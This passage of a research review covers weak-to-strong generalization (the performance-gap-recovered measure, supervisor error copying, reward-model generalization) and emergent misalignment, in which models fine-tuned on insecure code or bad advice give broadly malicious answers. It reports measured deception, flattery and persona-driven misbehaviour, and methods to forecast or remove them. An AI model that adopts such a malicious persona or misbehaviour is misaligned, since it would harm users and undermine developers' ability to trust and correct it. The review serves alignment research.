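Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this contest at OpenAI with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They wanted a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model (the supervisor) on true labels and used it to label fresh examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model (the student) on the supervisor's labels and a copy of the larger model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

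$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the label errors did not reduce the student's performance.

A more accurate student can have a lower PGR, as a side experiment with ImageNet photographs showed. The supervisor was AlexNet, which got 56.6% right, and the students were linear readouts from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. One student scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. A student built on a stronger version of DINO scored 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42%.

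The main experiments covered three families of tasks. The table gives the results of ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | A yes-or-no label, such as whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when student and supervisor are close in size | PGR falls |
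| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Which of two replies people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments on the same 22 datasets plus a few others, and also found a positive PGR on all but four. However, it used a modified loss by default, which raises PGR considerably.

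### Concept salience

Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model generalises well from poor labels when the concept is already salient to it, meaning that the model represents the concept prominently and training only has to elicit it. They don't define salience exactly, but they looked for evidence of it using prompts, extra training and linear probes.

The prompting test covered seven of the language tasks. If a model can do a task after reading a short instruction and five correctly labelled examples, it must have learned most of what the task requires in pretraining. Small models did badly at this, but on many of the tasks the largest were competitive with models fine-tuned on true labels. PGR on language tasks also rose with model size, as the salience account would predict. But larger models are better at almost everything, and the researchers did not check whether the tasks that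 were easiest to prompt also had the highest PGR.

Chess fits the account poorly. Larger models also solved more puzzles without fine-tuning, probably because their pretraining text included many games, yet PGR fell as the student got larger. Some students trained by a much weaker supervisor even did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

The extra-training test comes closer to testing cause and effect. Burns and colleagues took the pairs of replies used for reward modelling, removed the human preferences, and trained the models to predict the text itself. They expected this to make the quality of a reply more salient. Afterwards, PGR was about 10 to 20 points higher, even when measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training. Stopping the student's training at its best point, which requires true labels, brought PGR to 30–40%. The test resembles the experiment that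 Lovering and colleagues proposed, in which extra training makes a feature easier to extract before the ambiguous data arrive. But Burns and colleagues didn't measure salience before and after the extra training, so something other than salience may have produced the gain. Some of the replies may also have come from people or stronger models, whose text could contain hints about quality.

The probing test gave these average accuracies on a subset of the language tasks:

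| Training of the strong model | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen pretrained model, with true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, then a linear probe with true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning with true labels | 82% |

The 72% shows that a linear readout can't recover everything the model could use. Fine-tuning on labels that contain errors closed 60% of the gap, so it made the true answer easier to read out. After fine-tuning, the student's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the 78% a probe could get from it. Similarly, the representations in Mendelson and Belinkov's debiased BERT models held information that the models' decisions did not follow.

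Only the 72% was available before the student was trained, and it is an average. A forecast would need a probe score for each task, compared with that task's PGR. It would also need a score for the proxy. Following Lovering and colleagues, this could be the code length of the supervisor's labels, compared with that of the true labels. No one appears to have published that comparison.

### How much the student copies

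Burns and colleagues measured copying by the student's agreement with its supervisor on test inputs. Let $a$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $c$ the share of cases in which the student gives the same answer when the supervisor is right, and $e$ the same share when the supervisor is wrong. For yes-or-no questions,

$$\text{agreement}=ac+(1-a)e,\qquad \text{student's accuracy}=ac+(1-a)(1-e)$$

If agreement is higher than $a$, then $e$ must be above zero, so the student has copied some errors. With invented values of $a=0.7$, $c=0.95$ and $e=0.6$, agreement is 84.5% and the student's accuracy is 78.5%. In this example, the student copies 60% of its supervisor's mistakes and is still 8.5 percentage points more accurate.

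In the experiments, the student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the student copied some of the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy. One possible explanation is that a small model's mistakes don't follow a pattern that a large model can easily represent.

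Copying also grew during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added 15 points to PGR on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling.

To reduce copying, the researchers added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f)$$

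Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy, $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ is the supervisor's label, and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to at most 0.75 early in training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The researchers had tuned it only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so GPT-4 was a fair test of it. The method assumes that about half the answers are "yes", which was true of these datasets by design. It helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size.

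### Errors that are easy to learn

These results may depend on the fact that the GPT-4 models had never trained to imitate small language models. A future system trained on vast amounts of human text, however, might be able to imitate human mistakes very easily. Burns and colleagues therefore constructed supervisors that made other kinds of errors.

In one experiment, the researchers took a model's frozen representations of school science questions and trained linear probes on only some of the numbers in each representation. These probes supervised a student that used all the numbers. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to make the labels equally inaccurate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor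 that used 300 of the numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the random errors, so it had filtered out the noise and kept the systematic mistakes.

A further experiment on the language tasks added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The strong model could then copy the supervisor just by reading that sentence. The average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss from around 0.8 to 0.046.

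Supervisor accuracy alone could not have predicted these results, because labels with the same error rate produced very different students. The results depended on how easily the student could learn the errors. They were predictable when the errors were very easy or very hard to learn, but real supervisors' errors fall somewhere in between.

In one realistic case, the supervisor has learned a shortcut. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses this case using linear regression on the two models' representations. The minority group is the examples in which the shortcut misleads, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Let $\eta_\ell$ be its share of the supervisor's training data and $\eta_u$ its share of the data that the supervisor labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the student always beats its supervisor once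 it has enough labels. If they differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink as $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$ grows, and the student may have no advantage even with unlimited data.

So if a supervisor was trained on data with 5% minority examples, the student could gain less from a balanced set of new images than from another set with 5%. This gain is the student's improvement over the supervisor, so it can shrink even when the student performs well. Liu and colleagues report that their image classification experiments agree with the theory. The theory gives a forecast before the student trains, but only to someone who already knows the shortcut and can count the examples that contradict it. It also assumes that both models' representations contain everything the task needs.

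### Forecasts from the two representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a measure that needs no true labels. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear readout to fixed representations. Let $y$ be the list of $n$ true labels. The matrix $P_w$ picks out the part of any list of labels that the supervisor's main representations can express, and $P_s$ does the same for the student. The supervisor then misses roughly $(I-P_w)y$, where $I$ leaves a list unchanged. The student reproduces only the part of this error that its own representations can express. Under the paper's assumptions, the average squared difference between a student trained on the supervisor's labels and one trained on true labels is approximately

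$$\Big\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,y\Big\rVert^2$$

In their worked example, the true answer is a number $y$ drawn from a standard bell curve. The supervisor's representation mixes $y$ with independent noise $\zeta$, and its best prediction is $0.6y+0.49\zeta$, with a mean squared error of 0.40. The student's representation contains $y$ but not $\zeta$, so on new inputs it predicts $0.6y$, with an error of 0.16. The student has learned from the supervisor to predict values too close to zero, but it has not learned the noise. If the task were only to say whether $y$ is positive, the student would make no mistakes.

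Xue and colleagues remove $y$ from the formula by using only the size of $P_s(I-P_w)$, which limits how large the difference can be for any labels. They kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor, using 150 small transformers as supervisors for predicting molecular properties and 50 supervisors for language tasks. In both settings, smaller values went with better student performance, and in the molecular experiments the value was a finer-grained predictor of that performance than the supervisor's size.

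This measurement comes closer than any other to a general forecast of weak-to-strong results, because it uses only pretrained representations and unlabelled inputs. But anyone making a real forecast would have to choose its two adjustable settings without seeing the students' results. The measurement also compares supervisors only for one student and one dataset, so it doesn't show whether the student will mostly follow the truth or the supervisor on a new task.

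Other theories use the disagreement between the trained student and its supervisor, called the misfit. *Accuracy Is Not Value* credits Charikar and colleagues (2024) with the basic result. For squared error, if the possible students form a convex set that includes the truth, then ideally

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit}$$

In Xue and colleagues' example, the misfit is the variance of $0.49\zeta$, or 0.24, and 0.40 − 0.24 gives exactly 0.16. The misfit gives an estimate of the student's gain without requiring true labels, but only after the student has trained. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for other losses and warns against training the student for too long, which fits the drop in accuracy Burns and colleagues saw. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that the error a supervisor passes on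 to the student generally can't be inferred from its own error rate or from agreement on unlabelled data.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) looks at the training examples instead. Some contain an easy pattern that the weak model can use, some contain a hard one that it can't, and some contain both. The weak model correctly labels the examples that contain both, and the strong model can learn the hard pattern from them. The paper reports that the share of such examples often tracks the strong model's gain in real settings. Those examples alone would make a perfectly ambiguous training set, because either pattern would fit the labels, so the theory works only for a strong model already inclined to use the hard pattern.

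### Instruction-following or a familiar persona

Correct labels can also fit a proxy. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, the classifiers that developers use to score replies when training chatbots. They fine-tuned LLaMA models to pick whichever of two replies followed an instruction better, then tested them on different kinds of instruction. They built 69 such pairs of training and test sets and made the 15 hardest into a benchmark called GENIES.

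The 30-billion-parameter model generalised well between ordinary subjects. After training on Python problems, it picked the better reply to 84% of questions about US history. But on ordinary instructions, the reply that follows the instruction is usually also the one that a helpful, knowledgeable person on the internet would write. Other test sets used instructions for which these replies differ. When an instruction forbade something and mentioned a $100 reward for doing it, the model often picked the reply that disobeyed. It also tended to pick the right answer when the instruction asked for a wrong one.

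Clymer and colleagues compared these choices with a simple rule of picking the reply whose text the model predicted better before fine-tuning. Across the test sets, the rule's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The fine-tuned model picked the same reply as the rule on 70% of examples and the correct, instruction-following reply on 66%.

A lack of ability doesn't explain this. The model did well on most of the test sets when trained on them directly, and that score had almost no correlation with how well it generalised. The fine-tuning data also seems to explain little. Predictable replies were usually the better ones in that data, but how useful predictability was in a training set correlated only weakly (0.2) with how much the model's later mistakes overlapped with the rule's. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining text are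 more salient, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

Reading the concept directly from the representations helped only a little. The best method took the difference between the model's average representations of good and bad replies and used it to score new replies. On the benchmark, it beat the predictability rule by 12 percentage points out of a possible 48 or so, compared with 4 for ordinary fine-tuning. The method was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 test sets.

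The predictability rule could serve as a forecast because it requires no fine-tuning. Its 0.7 correlation accounts for about half of the variation between test sets. But Clymer and colleagues found the correlation after the runs, and many of the 69 pairs share a training set.

Another way to forecast a model's behavior is to fine-tune a smaller one and see what it does. The 30-billion-parameter model's results had a correlation of 0.95 with those of a 13-billion-parameter model, 0.90 with 7 billion and 0.74 with 3 billion. This is better than the predictability rule, but the models differ in size by at most a factor of ten. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, which covered a far wider range of sizes, larger students copied fewer errors and had lower PGR in chess. A forecast from a much smaller model could miss such changes.

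## Narrow harmful fine-tuning data and broad misbehaviour

Clymer and colleagues trained reward models on data in which the better reply was usually also the one a helpful person on the internet would write, and the models learned partly to favour that kind of writer. Harmful training data can be ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose every example in a training set pairs a request for code with code that has a hidden security flaw. A model could learn "write insecure code when asked for code" or "give harmful answers to everything". Both rules fit every example, because the set contains no requests about anything else.

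Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples like these. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most answers were not misaligned even on the selected questions, so the model had not fully adopted the general rule.

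In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for the flawed code for a security course. The code stayed the same, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The rule "give harmful answers" doesn't fit these examples, because insecure code is a helpful answer to someone who needs it for teaching. The request explains the bad code, much as the added sentence does in inoculation prompting.

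It isn't obvious beforehand which rule should be easier to learn. The general rule is shorter, since it has no condition about the subject. But it would change how a chat model answers every question, while the narrow rule would change only its answers about code.

### Where the effect appears

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Wrong advice in any of them made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and correct advice did not. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward is a single number with far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that the broad behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

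Emergent misalignment is less consistent in open models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Larger models tended to be more strongly affected (the correlation with size was 0.67). The models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. So the order in which a model learns the two rules may matter, as well as which rule it ends up with.

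Results also depend on the choice of test questions and the form of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with the same rate on the eight questions misbehave in different ways. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to the examples' length. With the lengths matched, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

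### Efficiency and stability

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025 onward) compared models that had learned the narrow rule with models that had learned the general one. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before fine-tuning and $\Delta$ the change that training makes. Their first measure, efficiency, is how low the training loss

$$L(\theta_0+\Delta)$$

gets for a given size $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ of the change. Their second, stability, is how well a solution keeps its low loss when someone perturbs the weights. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise the result as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one.

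Efficiency could influence the choice between the narrow and general rules because fine-tuning starts at $\Delta=0$, closer to solutions that need only a small change. Similarly, gradient descent in Puli and colleagues' linear models approached the separating rule with the smallest weights. Stability resembles the flat basins that Scimeca and colleagues found around the colour solution. As with those basins, measuring efficiency or stability requires first producing a model that follows the narrow rule. The two measures can explain why ordinary training favours the general rule, but they can't predict this from the pretrained model alone.

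Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrow solution by varying only the learning rate. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) on risky financial advice with several schedules, some smooth and some cyclic. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions than the other. The largest such advantage shrank steadily as they added test questions, as it would if it were mostly sampling noise. Lower training loss usually went with more misalignment. This fits the claim that the narrow solution is hard to find, although a test on one model and one dataset can't rule out that some schedule would find it.

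Nadaf tested a different geometric explanation on Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters): that the loss is unusually flat along the directions that make the model reckless, so training could move the model along them with almost no increase in loss. The loss instead rose roughly with the square of the distance, as usual, and total curvature was about seven times higher than along random directions. This measurement used a loss on the model's behaviour, not the fine-tuning loss around each solution, so it doesn't contradict the stability result.

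### A direction for a persona

Many researchers describe the general rule as a persona, meaning a type of speaker that the model can imitate. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure a persona's traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically collects its associated activations. The vector $v$ is the difference between the average activations of a group with the trait and a group without it.

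The vector can be turned into a score for a training set before any training. For each prompt $x_i$, one takes the activations for the training answer $y_i$ and for the answer $\hat y_i$ that the untrained model would give itself, and computes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This is the projection difference, which is large when the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do. Without the subtraction, a set of medical questions might score high on recklessness just because it mentions injuries.

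A score of this general kind failed in Nadaf's experiments. Nadaf computed a geometric score for each training example on the model before fine-tuning, intending to rank the training sets by how much broad misalignment they cause. The average scores were all negative, and risky financial advice (−0.040) and reckless advice on extreme sports (−0.017) scored below educational code (−0.003), which should have ranked lowest. Reversing the sign would put financial advice first and sports second, as in Nadaf's judged rates, but this wouldn't count as a prediction because the sign would be chosen after seeing the results.

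There is reasonable evidence that such personas exist before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form early in pretraining and still steer the model after later training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation had become more active, and web pages that matched the influential features often told stories about villains.

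Pretraining text may matter less for whether fine-tuning can bring out the bad persona. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models pretrained on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. They behaved differently before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets misaligned all of them.

A single direction may also be too simple. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. A persona vector built from self-descriptions could miss the second group.

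### Removing the persona during fine-tuning

Erasure experiments on BERT left open what happens when someone removes one of two competing features and then fine-tunes. Nadaf tested a version of this. To find the persona directions, he had the original model read the same answer after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from how the instruction described the speaker. The directions found from four unrelated subjects largely overlapped, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

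Deleting these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned at the highest strength that kept the text coherent.

The narrow behaviour also disappeared. The model's score for following the harmful training data, on the subject of that data, fell from 0.90 to 0.00, so removing the general rule did not make the model adopt the narrow one. Nadaf warns that both scores come from the same judge's alignment ratings, so anything that raises those ratings in general would produce this drop. He also suggests that reckless advice in one subject may itself be part of the persona. The two rules would then not be separate features the way colour and shape are, and a ratio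 between them would be harder to define.

### Forecasts from the untrained model

Nadaf also made a forecast from the first training step. He chose one misaligned and one aligned answer to each of a set of unrelated questions and defined the margin $M$ as the difference in their log-probabilities, so $M$ rises as the misaligned answer becomes more likely. The forecast for a training set with loss $L$ is

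$$R=\big\langle\nabla M(\theta_0),\,u\big\rangle,\qquad u=-\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(\theta_0)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the first step that Adam, the usual training algorithm, would take. A positive $R$ means this step makes misaligned answers more likely. This is close to the neural tangent kernel that Lim and colleagues used.

The first training step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of questions. Over the next 375 steps, the forecast's correlation with the actual change in margin across questions was 0.77 to 0.80. But the forecast mostly captured how easily each question shifts, whatever the training data. A step on ordinary chat raised the margin slightly more than a step on insecure code. A judge rated 1.8–5.2% of freely written answers from the models trained on insecure code as misaligned, compared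 with 4.5–8.0% from those trained on the educational version. The small difference that the forecast showed between the two datasets therefore did not appear in the models' answers.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. They average the model's internal activations at the end of each training example and add a multiple of this average,

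$$\tilde a=a+\alpha\,\bar h$$

to the activations $a$ while the untrained model answers test questions. Here $\bar h$ is the average and $\alpha$ sets its strength. They used training data from which people and language models had filtered out any visible link to a target, such as pandas, but which still changed how often the model named that target as its favourite. The table shows the percentages for Qwen3 (14 billion parameters).

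| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The forecast was close for two targets, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. Wang, Xu and colleagues also chose the best result for $\alpha$ from 0 to 8, so even the good forecasts partly reflect knowledge of the outcome. On code, the method predicted an unsafe-answer rate of 44.9% after training on insecure examples, close to the actual 45.4%. But training on secure code raised the rate even more, from 40.8% to 47.9%, so this experiment had no emergent misalignment to forecast. The method's advantage is that it uses less GPU time, 449 seconds for the panda data against 2,519 for fine-tuning.

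New York was an unstable target, as even ordinary training data without a hidden preference reduced its share to 0.8%. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the more often a model named an animal before training, the more that rate fluctuated during fine-tuning on neutral data (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87), with no consistent direction. The starting rate may therefore predict how much a trait will change but not in which direction.

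### Forecasts from reading the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of forecasts made before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, with 200 multiple-choice questions each. They counted a failure as having emerged if it increased significantly and by more than it would under harmless fine-tuning. The forecaster had to predict whether each failure would emerge for the five strongest models and for datasets it had not seen.

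Each forecaster's score is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure emerged than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that read a sample of the data and predicted the outcome directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The target models scored 0.45, worse than chance, when they forecast their own behaviour.

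The researchers' own system scored 0.80. One language model inspects the dataset and writes a report, and another rates how coherently the data push towards each failure. A logistic regression combines four numbers:

- how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how coherently the data push towards this failure
- the highest such rating for any of the failures, a measure of how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour
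- how often the untrained model already shows this failure

The regression relies almost entirely on the third number. This result fits the persona account, since a dataset that strongly encourages one kind of bad behaviour tends to produce several. The model's failure rate before fine-tuning was a poor predictor by itself, with an AUROC of 0.41.

The system's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were positive, so always predicting 22% would score about 0.172. The forecasts are useful but leave most of the uncertainty. The outcomes it forecasts are also multiple-choice answers. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to filter training data, the models did better on the multiple-choice test in most cases but showed no clear benefit in a test with open-ended conversations.

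Lovering and colleagues' forecast depends on how easily features can be extracted from the pretrained model, whereas this one depends mainly on what the dataset contains. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in their outcomes than the choice of model. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that the same data misalign some models and not others, which a forecast based mostly on the data can't easily explain.

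### The persona as a confounder

A confounder is a common cause that makes two things go together. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that the way people build a harmful dataset is such a cause. The insecure code came from GPT-4o under an instruction to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious person would, so every example combines a task (insecure code) with a persona (someone concealing bad intent). They write the model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as an average over personas $p$:

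$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_p P(y\mid x,p)\,P(p\mid x)$$

Fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more likely for every prompt, including prompts on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. This explains why the misbehaviour is broad and why the educational requests prevent it.

Their method finds the persona without a label for it. They assume that learning the persona changes the weights in the same direction on every example, while learning the task changes them in many directions, because SQL injection and weak encryption require different changes. They also assume that the persona causes a larger change, since the pretrained model assigns low probability to code coming from a malicious author. If both assumptions hold, the largest component of the total weight change approximates the persona. They fine-tune the model once, extract this component from each part of the network, then restart training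 and remove it from every update.

After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of a 32-billion-parameter coding model's answers were misaligned, or 59.1% when incoherent answers were kept in the scoring. The new method reduced both figures to zero. The model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, the new method reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the model followed its training data equally well. In these experiments, the models could therefore learn something close to the narrow rule when training could not strengthen the suspected persona.

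Nadaf got a different result when he removed his persona directions from the training updates. Broad misalignment was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the removal. The results may differ because the directions came from different sources, although the two experiments also used different models and data. Nadaf took his directions from the activations of the original model, and he reports that, once translated into weights, they overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took theirs from a completed fine-tune. If the source of the directions explains the results, the directions that matter for training may be hard to find before fine-tuning.

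Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for unwanted features before training and without a list of candidates. They start with pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate concepts, they test which concepts differ between the preferred and rejected replies. On a widely used open dataset, they found that training would weaken the model's resistance to requests designed to get around its safeguards. The method identifies concepts that go with the preference, but several may do so equally well, and extractability is supposed to predict which of them the model will use.

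### Comparison with code length

The table compares these measures with the whole-model code length of Lovering and colleagues.

| Measure | What it is taken on | Before the main training? | Needs a named candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online code length | The pretrained model, fine-tuned separately on each feature | Yes | Yes, both features |
| Efficiency and stability | Finished models that follow each rule | No | Yes, both rules |
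| Projection difference | The untrained model's activations on the training answers and its own | Yes | Yes, a trait |
| First training step | The untrained model's gradients on the data and on test answers | Yes | Yes, examples of misaligned answers |
| Added average activation | The untrained model's answers to test questions | Yes | Yes, a behaviour to test |
| Rating by a language model | The text of the dataset, with results from earlier runs | Yes | Yes, a list of failures |
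| Largest weight component | The weight change from a trial fine-tune | No | No |
| Concept search in preference data | A model's features on preferred and rejected replies | Yes | No |

Only code length and the comparison of finished models measure both the general rule and the narrow one. The other measures estimate how strongly the data push the model towards the general rule, but not how hard the narrow rule would be to learn. No published study seems to have computed code lengths for this case, though one could do so with two sets of answers, one harmful in every subject and the other harmful only about code. Subtracting the final model's code length from each online total would give an estimate of how hard each rule is to learn.

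A developer could add the ordinary answers to the training set as evidence against the general rule. They would be easy to produce, because the model can write them before fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, though the results on answer length in *An Emergent Mirage* are a reason to check how long such a repair lasts.
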